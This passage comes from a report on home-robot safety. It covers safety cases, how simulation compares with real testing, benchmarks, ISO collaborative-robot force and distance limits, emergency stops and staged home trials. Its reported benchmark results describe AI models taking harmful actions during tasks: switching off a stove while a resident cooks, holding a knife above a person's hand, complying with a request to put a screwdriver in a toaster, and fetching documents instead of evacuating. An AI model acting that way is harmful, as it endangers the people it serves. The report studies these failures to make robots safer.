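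The force safeguard shows why test details matter. A horizontal pull at height h tips a pitcher of mass m and base radius r when the force exceeds mgr/h, where g is gravitational acceleration, provided the pitcher does not slide first. An empty 0.8-kilogram pitcher with a base radius of 5 centimetres and a handle 15 centimetres above the table tips at about 2.6 newtons. With 1.2 litres of water in it, it tips at about 6.5 newtons. If an engineer tested only full pitchers, a robot set to stop at 5 newtons could pass every test and then break an empty pitcher in the first home.

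Engineers can run these tests with an unbreakable pitcher of the same weight and shape. If someone has to catch it, the engineers should record a rescue rather than a success, as Tsai and colleagues recommend for all such tests.

The simplest safeguard is to add anything with a cord to the list of forbidden objects. This rules out the lamp, but not a tablecloth with a vase on it or a toy tangled in a phone charger.

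### From hazard analysis to safety case

A monitoring board could require a safety case for a home robot, as California does for driverless cars. A short case for this hazard might claim that the robot, running the tested software version in the five stage 1 homes, will not pull a breakable object off a surface by moving something attached to it.

The company would argue that a pitcher could fall only if three safeguards all failed. The scope check blocks objects with cords, the robot inspects everything else for attachments before lifting it, and the arm stops if the load rises 2 newtons above the object's weight. The evidence would be the results of the paired tests, logs of the scope check blocking corded objects, and calibration records for the force sensor. Tsai and colleagues would also have the company state its assumptions, identify who can change or bypass the safeguards, and describe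 what the robot can still do to recover if they fail.

This case is most likely to fail in its claim about all three safeguards, because their failures may not be independent. Suppose each safeguard misses one caught cord in ten. If the misses were independent, all three would fail together once in 1,000 times. But the scope check and the inspection both depend on the robot's cameras. If the same glare causes both to miss the cord, all three safeguards would fail together once in 100 times. Tsai and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a planner, a monitor and a controller each work as designed but rely on the same outdated view of the room.

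The evidence may also come from a different situation than the one the claim covers. For example, sixty runs with desk lamps on a laboratory table provide little evidence of how well a robot would handle a charger cable under a pile of magazines.

A third weakness is relying on a safeguard that its supplier does not guarantee. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's published information sheet, bars customers from using it for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A company might use such a model to plan household tasks like tidying, but it would need a separate safeguard to protect children.

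Safety cases also go out of date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose safety case adequately covers code written by people. When its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the code, the safety team has to look for new ways the software could fail, even though the robots' work has not changed.

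### What simulation can predict

Testing before a robot enters a home should start in simulation, the cheapest and least dangerous option, and become progressively more realistic. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a house with a robot, networked sensors and residents, and ran six models twice on each of 20 tasks. The same smoke alarm could be caused by an overheating pan, a fire, normal cooking or a faulty sensor. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.9%. Across all models, 42 of the 122 failed runs included a forbidden action, such as turning off the stove while a resident was cooking, and 16 omitted a required one.

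HomeLoop then tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten other simulated homes. On tasks that could be compared across homes, its success rate fell from 60.3% in the original house to 42.0% in the new ones. The model had left the resident's cooking alone in the original house, but it switched off the stove in seven of the eight new homes where this task was tried. A company that tests in only one simulated home may therefore overestimate how well its robot will perform in others. HomeLoop also leaves out low-level motor control, so it could not show a cord dragging a pitcher off a table.

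*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared the same robot policies in simulation and on real robots. Every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In one task, a policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Much of the trouble with bins arose because the real bin was lighter, so the robot could easily knock it out of place.

Simulation can also underestimate real performance. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in 100% of real attempts and 34% of simulated ones. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general tasks, but only 0.74 once precision tasks were included. In one precision task, putting glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones.

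Simulation therefore seems good at ranking policies but poor at predicting how often one will succeed. An engineer can use it to choose between two software versions and to look for failures, but should not expect to predict the number of accidents in stage 1 by multiplying a simulated accident rate by 300 robot-hours. These comparisons also measured only task completion in laboratories.

### Benchmarks of contextual safety

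Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series is the best-known set of benchmarks for whether models understand everyday dangers. The second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), includes 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos generated from American hospital injury reports. It also includes 164 images that test whether models respect a robot's physical limits, such as the weight it can lift.

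The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. On video, two of them scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower. When asked to point at objects while respecting the robot's limits, models broke those limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These scores are now old, but the gap between written scenarios and video is worth testing for in any new model.

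*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that this test does not certify the whole machine or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

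More recently, Zhu and colleagues had models control a simulated arm through 92 tasks, three times each. They counted both actual harm and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Without the extra checks, Gemini 4 Argon caused actual or potential harm in 9% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 18% and GPT-6 Luna in 61%. With the checks, the rates were 6%, zero, 1% and 13%. These results support adding an external check much more strongly than they support trusting any one model, but the arm was fixed at a tabletop, and a home robot also moves around.

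A company has to repeat such tests whenever it changes the model. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models a written fire-evacuation problem 100 times each, with important documents elsewhere in the building as a distraction. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time, but its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose it only 67 times and went for the documents in most of the other runs.

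### Mock apartments and staged faults

A mock apartment has real furniture, floors and lighting, but nobody lives there. Published safety results from these apartments are hard to find. GigaAI's breakfast test in a model apartment, for instance, produced a serving time but no injury or near-miss rate. Tsai and colleagues propose a shared "safety arena" with an annual competition, but it is still a proposal. Robots would do household tasks there while testers introduce dangers found in simulation.

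Until such results exist, a company has to design its own tests. The fall in Gemma's score is a reason to use several apartments and let outsiders arrange the furniture. Running tasks one after another without resetting the room could also reveal problems like the paint-stained cloth. Tests in unoccupied apartments still cannot show what happens when residents get bored with watching the robot or start leaving things in its way.

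Staged faults test how a robot responds when something goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues also ran 13 tasks on a real arm, once with each of five models. Some tasks included a surprise, such as a hand entering the basket into which the robot was about to lower a knife. Gemini 4 Argon kept moving the knife above the hand. Without the extra checks, each model caused actual or potential harm in two to ten of its 13 runs. With them, four models caused none, but Grok 4.7 still did so in five. Even a robot that fails a fifth of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 13 runs without a failure, so 13 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate that high.

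In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people. On the real arm, neither model safely completed a task that required moving a cleaver around a person's hand or passing someone a small knife, and many attempts ended before the necessary movement. A simulation can therefore mislead a company about how a robot will behave around people, as well as how well it will grip objects.

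Stopping needs its own tests. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. A robot braking evenly from one metre a second would need about 7 centimetres more room for the gentler stop. The experiment used a fixed arm, so it does not show whether a robot on wheels would stay upright.

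### Outside testers

A company's engineers tend to test the failures they have already thought of. Outsiders may try others, and they have no stake in the robot passing. Leet and colleagues set up their tests of unsafe requests in under two days and then needed three to eight hours for each additional model, so an outside group could repeat the tests on every important software version.

Their results cover four requests on one table, with models tested without a scope check. They show that a model will usually put a screwdriver in a toaster when asked, but not how often people at home would ask, or whether a finished product would block the request. Testers of a home robot therefore need the complete version that the company will deliver, and the freedom to choose their own tests.

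### Entry conditions for the first five homes

For the illustrative trial, the company and its monitoring board might agree on these conditions before seeing any results.

| Evidence (illustration) | Amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope check | 200 forbidden and 200 permitted requests, half of them from outsiders | No movement towards a forbidden object; at least 180 permitted tasks completed |
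| Hazard tests | 60 physical runs for each cause in the hazard analysis | No harm and no rescue |
| Simulation | Every permitted task in 100 home layouts | A written explanation and a fix for every harmful run |
| Contextual-safety benchmark | Three runs per task with the complete software | No harmful runs |
| Mock apartments | 100 robot-hours in three apartments | No injury hazard; no unexplained near miss |
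| Staged faults | 20 runs each with a lost connection, a blocked camera, a power cut and a person stepping into the robot's path | Safe state every time, within the time given in the safety case |
| Contact | Force measurements on the arms, grippers and base | Within the limits for collaborative robots |
| Outside testers | Five days with the delivery version | No unresolved finding that could lead to severe injury |
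| Home inspection | One visit to each home | Forbidden objects locked away; stove off at the wall |
| Safety case | One document, tied to a software version | Written agreement from every board member |

If the robot's true failure rate were 5% or higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing sixty runs without a failure. That is reasonable evidence when a failure means a broken pitcher, but far too little when it could mean a house fire, so the scope requires the stove to be switched off at the wall rather than relying on the robot to leave it alone.

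The company also has to show that the robot completes permitted tasks, because a robot that did almost nothing could pass most of the other tests. In a smaller set of 39 simulated runs by Zhu and colleagues, a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API caused no harm, but only 28% of its runs counted as safe successes.

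## Limiting force, speed and distance: what collaborative-robot standards offer

One condition for entering the first five homes was that the robot's arms, grippers and base stay within the force limits for collaborative robots. Those limits come from factories, where engineers have two main ways of letting people work near a moving robot without a fence. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but moves slowly enough that a collision should not hurt them. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before anyone can reach it.

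The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out both methods in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025 it incorporated the specification into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025). *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the contact limits did not change. But ISO now uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the arm together with its gripper, load and surroundings, and no longer for a robot by itself. Unlike a factory arm, which may keep the same application for years, a home robot changes its application every time it picks up something new.

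### The speed at which a blow starts to hurt

The contact model treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot behind the blow, the other is the part of the body that it pushes, and the spring is the flesh in between. The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force on the person is greatest. Because momentum is conserved, the energy stored in the spring is then ½μv², where

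μ = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

A spring of stiffness k pushing back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within a limit F:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each part of the body. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness 25 newtons per millimetre and the mass 40 kilograms. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 newtons for contacts shorter than half a second.

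It estimates the robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. An arm with 18 kilograms of moving parts, carrying a 1-kilogram object, counts as 10 kilograms. μ is then 8 kilograms, and v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres a second, a slow walking pace. At that speed, the chest would compress by 11 millimetres and absorb 1.6 joules.

The permitted speed varies a great deal with the part of the body, and with whether the person can move away.

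| Body part | Steady force limit | Stiffness | Body mass in the model | Speed if the person can recoil | Speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

These speeds are for the same 10-kilogram robot mass. The "recoil" column uses the doubled limit, except for the face, where it uses the undoubled limit as a precaution. The "trapped" column uses the steady limit and treats the body part as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend for someone pinned against a surface.

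The choice of column greatly changes the speed limit for the hand. Suppose the robot traps a resident's hand against a worktop, senses the contact and backs off within half a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, that the specification's definitions conflict in this case. An assessor who goes by the short duration could use the doubled limit and the mass of a free hand, and allow 1.36 metres a second. One who goes by the trapping would allow only 0.16. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives the same lower figure for an arm made by the German company KUKA when it clamps someone. Homes are full of worktops, door frames and sofa backs against which a robot could trap someone, so a trial should use the lower figure.

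### When the whole robot is moving

The table assumes that the arm moves while the base stands still. If a 60-kilogram robot drives into someone, its full mass contributes to the impact, and the permitted speed for hitting the chest of a person who is free to move back falls from 0.63 to 0.36 metres a second. At one metre a second, the force would be about 775 newtons, nearly three times the limit.

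China's first national standards for humanoids instead recommend a single maximum speed near people, 0.5 metres a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027. One limit for every robot is easy to check, but a rigid 60-kilogram machine moving at that speed would hit an adult's chest with about 390 newtons, whereas a light arm could safely move a little faster.

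The worst case for a wheeled base is probably a shin pinned against a cupboard. Under the model and the steady limit, the 60-kilogram robot could approach at only 7 centimetres a second. Padding helps because it acts as a soft spring in front of a stiff one, which lowers their combined stiffness. A bumper that compresses by 26 millimetres under 130 newtons would raise the permitted speed to about 25 centimetres a second. The base would also have to stop driving forward on contact, since the formula covers only the impact, not the motors' push afterwards.

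All of this depends on knowing the robot's effective mass. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer's figures on the moving parts for only one of the four commercial arms they tested. Zanella and colleagues warn that the half-the-mass estimate is usually too cautious but sometimes not cautious enough, because effective mass changes with the arm's posture. A trial team should therefore use the formula to choose a starting speed, then measure the real forces. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO 10218-2 now includes guidance on these measurements, covering the stiffness and padding of the measuring device and how to test the worst cases.

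### Pain tests on healthy adults

Researchers at the University of Mainz produced the data behind the limits by pressing slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. ISO doubled the results for short impacts because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 people with pendulum blows and pinching, and has calculated limits for all 29 places. The evidence on adults is therefore better than it was in 2016, but ISO 10218-2 still uses the old limits. ISO said in the public part of the specification that it expected the values to change in later editions.

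For a healthy adult, pain normally begins well before injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a safety margin. That margin may be much smaller for someone with brittle bones or thin skin, and tests on healthy people can't show how much smaller. A blow that causes no pain can also harm a frail person. In the chest example, the person's body is moving at about 13 centimetres a second when the force peaks. A steady adult would take half a step back, but someone leaning on a walking frame might fall and break a hip.

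Adjusting the formula for children can make it less safe. Replacing the 40-kilogram body with a 10-kilogram one raises the permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.79 metres a second, because a lighter body recoils more easily, but that recoil might throw a toddler against a table leg. Engineers would need a lower force limit to correct for this, and the specification has none for children. A gripper level with an adult's stomach, where the limit is 110 newtons, may also be level with a small child's face, where the limit is 65 newtons even for adults.

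Collaborative-robot standards set no limits for pets, so a robot could respect every human limit and still crush the paw of a cat sleeping behind its wheel.

The limits are also meant for blunt surfaces. According to Zanella and colleagues, the force values are based on a contact area of no more than about one square centimetre. The same force applied through a fork tine with a one-square-millimetre tip would produce a hundred times as much pressure as over a full square centimetre. DGUV (2019), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, cites earlier findings that people's pain thresholds depend on the size and shape of the object touching them. ISO/TS 15066 sets no permitted speed for sharp contact, which engineers must prevent entirely.

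The model does not cover hot loads. An arm that nudges someone's shoulder at 0.2 metres a second is within the limit, but if it is holding a mug of tea, the person may be scalded. ISO 10218-2 also excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal (ISO, 2025). A trial has to rely on its operating scope to control contextual hazards like these, and the illustrative stage 1 scope bans knives and hot liquids.

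### Keeping a metre away

Speed and separation monitoring avoids the question of how much a blow hurts. The robot's sensors track people, and the robot stops if anyone comes closer than a set distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives ISO's formula for that distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the illustrative robot drives at 0.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

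| Term | Meaning | Value (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.05 m |
| S_s | Its braking distance | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m |
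| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.02 m |
| S | Required gap | 0.985 m |

The walking speed is ISO's default when the robot does not measure the person's speed. The total is in line with the roughly 0.8 metres that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculated for a small arm moving at the same speed.

A factory can mark off a metre of floor around a robot, but keeping that distance in a home would stop the robot from passing someone in a corridor. In a corridor one metre wide, a robot half a metre wide and a resident 45 centimetres across the shoulders would have only 5 centimetres between them, even if they kept to opposite walls. To stay 0.985 metres apart, they would need a corridor almost two metres wide.

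Better sensing reduces the distance a robot must keep from a person but does not solve the problem. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. It needs 0.24 metres, before adding C and the error in the person's position. With continuous tracking of the person, robots can keep working at about 0.2 metres, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Even at that distance, a robot would need a corridor 1.15 metres wide.

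The rule applies only to moving parts, so the robot can comply by stopping while the person squeezes past or, better, by waiting in a doorway until the corridor is clear. In a small kitchen it would spend much of its time standing still, and it could never hand anyone a glass of water, because a handover requires closing the gap completely.

Running children and loads that can spill make the required gap larger in homes. If a child runs at 3 metres a second, the gap grows to about 1.5 metres. A robot carrying water also needs a larger gap because it has to brake gently. In the experiment Tsai and colleagues described, braking over 0.87 seconds kept the water in the glass. With that braking time, the gap for a walking adult would be about 2 metres.

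The 2025 standard ties distance keeping more explicitly to functional safety, which means showing that the sensors, computers and brakes fail rarely enough, and fail safely when they do. Even dependable sensors on the robot cannot detect a toddler hidden behind a sofa.

A home robot will probably need both methods. It can cross an empty room at normal speed, then slow to the force-limited speeds when someone comes within a metre or two. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe earlier work that combined the two this way to keep an industrial arm productive.

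### When cutting the power is dangerous

An emergency stop on a factory arm usually ends with the motors off and the brakes locked. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres, and warns that one that collapses could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. A 65-centimetre drop in the average humanoid's centre of mass would release about 420 joules, more than 250 times what the model allows an adult's chest to absorb.

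Designers therefore keep the motors running until the robot has reached a stable position. In a Category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power and then switches off. Agility's Digit uses this kind of stop so that it does not fall over when someone presses its emergency button, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A powered stop depends on working electronics, so it matters that Digit also has a separate controller for safety functions, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains.

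Agility went further with Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026. The robot watches for people and, depending on what it detects, moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

Sitting down is a sensible safe state because a robot close to the floor has a much shorter distance to fall if its power fails. But sitting takes time and clear floor space, and the legs could trap a person's foot or a pet's tail on the way down. A dead battery or a snapped joint could also make the robot fall before it finished sitting. ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* quotes Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, as saying that no humanoid was yet certified to work outside a protected area.

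The illustrative robot is easier to stop safely than a humanoid, provided that its wheeled base is wide and heavy enough to keep it upright without power when both arms are stretched out. Its arms need brakes that hold when the power is cut, and its grippers must not open, or the robot would drop whatever it was carrying in an emergency stop. The stable base is a good reason to use a wheeled robot for a first home trial, although some wheeled robots balance on two wheels and would fall like a humanoid.

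### Which standard covers a home robot

None of the contact limits above was written for homes. ISO 10218-2 excludes household products and places open to the public or to adults who don't work there. It also excludes the hazards of moving a robot arm on a mobile base. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
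|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their applications | In force since February 2025 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servant robots | Current edition in June 2026 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots, personal and commercial | Final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

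ISO 13482 is the standard that fits the illustrative robot. It covers users of any age or ability and, where appropriate, pets and property. When it published the first edition, ISO (2014) warned that no comprehensive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from impacts. ISO 13482 therefore began without agreed figures for pain or injury in children. The standard with the best-developed figures excludes homes.

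ISO 25785-1 would fill the gap for robots like Digit, but only in workplaces closed to the public. ISO refers makers of household robots to ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, so a balancing humanoid in a living room would depend on that standard.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (May 2026) that the standard's draft revision will not be enough. The draft asks manufacturers to identify hazards and assess risks, but he says it has no binding limits, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from how people and robots affect each other. For example, a resident who expects the robot to wait may step in front of it, and the robot's swerve may startle her into a fall. Lee adds that older people, often the intended users,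 have no systematic place in the groups writing the standard.

The committee does not appear to have answered him in public. An ISO technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, weakens part of his criticism because it describes safety tests for the robots ISO 13482 covers. But the manufacturer decides which tests apply and with what settings, and may substitute others, so two companies could both follow the report and produce results that nobody can compare. He is right about the missing limits, but his complaint about enforcement is weaker, since enforcing standards is a job for governments.

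Lee also argues that a robot safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic robot. That is fair for the finished product, but a first trial has to start close to those conditions because agreed limits exist only for healthy adults.

### Limits a trial can use now

A trial can adopt the limits on steady force for healthy adults unchanged, as long as engineers measure the force the finished robot exerts with each gripper and type of load. It can also adopt the ban on sharp contact. The doubled limits for short impacts are reasonable in open space, but not where the robot could pin someone.

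Trials can also use the separation formula if they measure stopping times for each load and assume a higher walking speed wherever a child might appear. The formula can be used to set when the robot slows down, but it cannot be the only safeguard for the whole visit.

In stage 1, the illustrative robot could be limited to 0.5 metres a second when nobody is within two metres. When someone is closer, the padded base would drive at no more than 0.25 metres a second and the arms would move at no more than 0.16, the limit for a trapped hand. The limit for a trapped face is only half that, so the arms would also stay below shoulder height and stop if anyone bent down near them.

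There are no agreed contact limits for children, frail adults or pets. In Stage 1, the robot puts down its load and waits when it encounters children or pets, and the company should exclude frail residents until it has its own evidence. The robot's base must stop too, because a robot that stops only its arms can still roll over a hand on the floor.

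## Dividing the trial into stages

Most buyers will want a robot that can do more than the limits for the first five homes allow, such as handling glass as well as plastic and working when no engineer is watching. Each of these changes adds risk, so the company has to decide beforehand, as drug developers have done for decades, what order to make them in and which results would justify the next one.

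### What each phase of a drug trial is for

Before people take a new drug, researchers test it in animals. In Phase I, they give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses people tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for common side effects and signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment by randomly assigning hundreds or thousands of patients to one or the other. In Phase IV, they follow patients after the drug goes on sale, partly because a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a Phase III trial of 3,000.

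Phase I cancer trials give increasing doses to successive small groups of patients. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) reports that 96.7% of the trials published in 2007 and 2008 used the 3+3 rule. Doctors give three patients the same dose and watch for serious side effects that disrupt daily life and need treatment. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them has a serious side effect. The trial stops if two or more patients have serious side effects at the same dose.

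Suppose three patients take 10 milligrams without serious side effects. The next three take 20, and one of them falls seriously ill. Three more take 20 and stay well. Since only one of the six patients on that dose fell ill, the next group takes 33 milligrams. Two of that group fall ill, so the trial stops, and the researchers might name 20 milligrams as the maximum tolerated dose.

The rule is easy to follow but provides little information from each group. Jaki and colleagues calculate that one serious side effect in three patients is compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 90.6%. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients still has a 17% chance of passing. They prefer statistical models that combine the results from every dose, and cite a finding that 55% of patients receive the best dose under such designs, compared with 35% under the 3+3 rule.

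A home trial can copy the small groups and prewritten rule of cancer trials, but not their threshold. Cancer researchers usually look for a dose at which 20% to 33% of patients have serious side effects, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, because the disease is worse than the side effects. That rate of serious harm would be unacceptable for a robot that folds laundry. Even if none of the five stage 1 homes has an injury during the month, the robot could still injure someone in as many as 45% of homes a month, at the usual 95% confidence.

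### How devices and new operations differ

Makers of medical devices, like robot companies, keep changing the product as they learn. FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* lets them try an early version on a few patients to check its basic safety and function, and perhaps change the design. *The FDA EFS Program* (Abel and Upadhye, 2026) explains that this makes sense when the maker can't learn what it needs to know from more laboratory tests. The maker then settles the design and runs a pivotal study, which provides the main evidence for approval.

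New operations have their own sequence of trial stages, called IDEAL. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, give three reasons: results depend on the surgeon's skill, the technique changes during early use, and surgeons and patients often have preferences that make random assignment difficult. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* describes the stages. Stage 0 covers work before the first patient, and stage 1 is the first use in a person. In stage 2a the team keeps modifying the technique, and in stage 2b several hospitals settle on the procedure and the patients it suits. Stage 3 compares the settled version with standard treatment, and stage 4 follows patients for years through registers. For surgical robots that use AI, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* also recommends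 testing the AI components separately before trying them in simulators.

In the illustrative home trial, stage 1 resembles an early feasibility study, stage 2 resembles IDEAL's stage 2b, and stage 3 comes closest to a pivotal study.

Companies often sell before they reach the later stages. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found in 2023 that most surgical robots had published results only up to stage 2b. Only Intuitive had a full evaluation, and it had had more than twenty years to complete it. The review cites IDEAL's chair, who blames competition between manufacturers for adoption moving faster than evaluation. AI systems for care at home are even less advanced. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 AI care systems and found four in sustained use, all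 of which leave people to act. None of the 22 systems that prepare or take action themselves had got past a pilot. A home-robot company will face the same commercial pressure after good stage 2 results, so it should commit in writing to finishing stage 3 before it sells anything.

### What plays the part of the dose

A drug trial usually increases one variable, the dose, while a home robot trial has at least six to increase: the robot's active hours, its speed, the weight it carries, the danger of its tasks, its distance from its supervisor, and the vulnerability of the people around it.

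These factors affect risk in different ways. Doubling the hours should double the number of accidents but leave the rate per robot-hour unchanged, unless residents stop paying attention. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy of a blow, and a heavier load does more damage when it falls. Task danger rises in jumps, since replacing a plastic cup with a kettle introduces the risk of scalding. A more distant supervisor takes longer to respond to a mistake. At 0.25 metres a second, the base travels 25 centimetres if an engineer in the room takes one second to react, and 75 centimetres if a remote operator takes three. Residents also differ in vulnerability, so a nudge that bruises one can break another's hip.

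Raising these one at a time lets the company tell which change caused a problem. If the robot starts handling glass on the same day that the engineer leaves the room, and near misses triple, the company won't know whether to withdraw the glass or bring back the engineer.

It is safer to make the two changes separately and then watch the full combination for a month, though statisticians might object that this is inefficient. The company could learn about both changes at once by splitting 20 homes into four groups of five, with and without glass, and with and without an engineer. It would also learn whether glass is more dangerous when the engineer is away, which separate steps might miss. But five households would get the riskiest combination on the first day, before anyone had tried either change alone.

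Medical teams have already raised risk in stages. In *Prospective development study of the Versius Surgical System*, surgeons used a new robot for throat and mouth operations on benign disease before operating on cancer, and reported instrument problems to the manufacturer. In *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026), researchers ran full sessions of a robot-led mental exercise with healthy older adults before offering it to people with dementia.

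In *Fostering Robots*, Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández (2025) propose a similar approach for household robots. Ordinary families would host a robot for a limited time while it progressed from working in one room to several, and then to small household projects with tools. The robot would have to pass a safety check before moving to each new stage. The plan has no results yet, and its second step introduces several changes at once, including more rooms, lifts and variable lighting.

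### The stages of the home trial

The illustrative trial keeps speed and load at their stage 1 limits throughout, which leaves four doses to raise.

| Illustration | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | After sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (30 days per stage) | 5 homes, 2 active hours a day: 300 robot-hours | 20 homes, 4 hours: 2,400 | 100 homes, 4 hours: 12,000 | Every buyer joins a register for two years |
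| Tasks | Tidy toys and clothes, fold laundry, load plastic dishes, clear tables | The same, plus glasses and china | As stage 2 | As stage 3 |
| People | Healthy adults; the robot waits if a child, visitor or pet comes in | As stage 1 | Also disabled adults, in 10 of the homes; the robot still waits for children, visitors and pets | As stage 3 |
| Supervision | An engineer in the room | One remote operator per robot; an engineer 15 minutes away | One remote operator for five robots | Remote help, with limits set from stage 3 results |
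| Conditions for moving up | No injury; a cause and a fix for every near miss | No injury needing treatment; operators stop the robot in time in every staged test | Injury rate below the limit set before the trial | New tasks or groups of people need a new trial |
| Events that send it back | Any injury, or any movement towards a forbidden object: back to the mock apartment | An injury needing treatment, or the same near miss in two homes: back to stage 1 | A severe injury, or a shared fault that could cause one: back to stage 2 | A pattern of injuries that stage 3 missed: back to stage 3 |

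Moving up also requires the monitoring board's agreement.

Between stages 1 and 2, the company would make its changes in steps. For the first five days, robots in the 20 new homes would keep to stage 1 hours, tasks and supervision, so that the company could attribute any rise in near misses to the new homes. The robots would then work four hours a day for ten days, handling glass only in the last five. After that, the engineers would leave and the 30 days of stage 2 would begin. This run-in adds 1,000 robot-hours, which do not count towards the 2,400, and 1,000 hours of engineers' time. It is expensive, but if trouble starts on day 11, the company knows to take away the glass. Stage 3 needs a similar run-in, with one operator per robot at first and an engineer in the room with each disabled resident.

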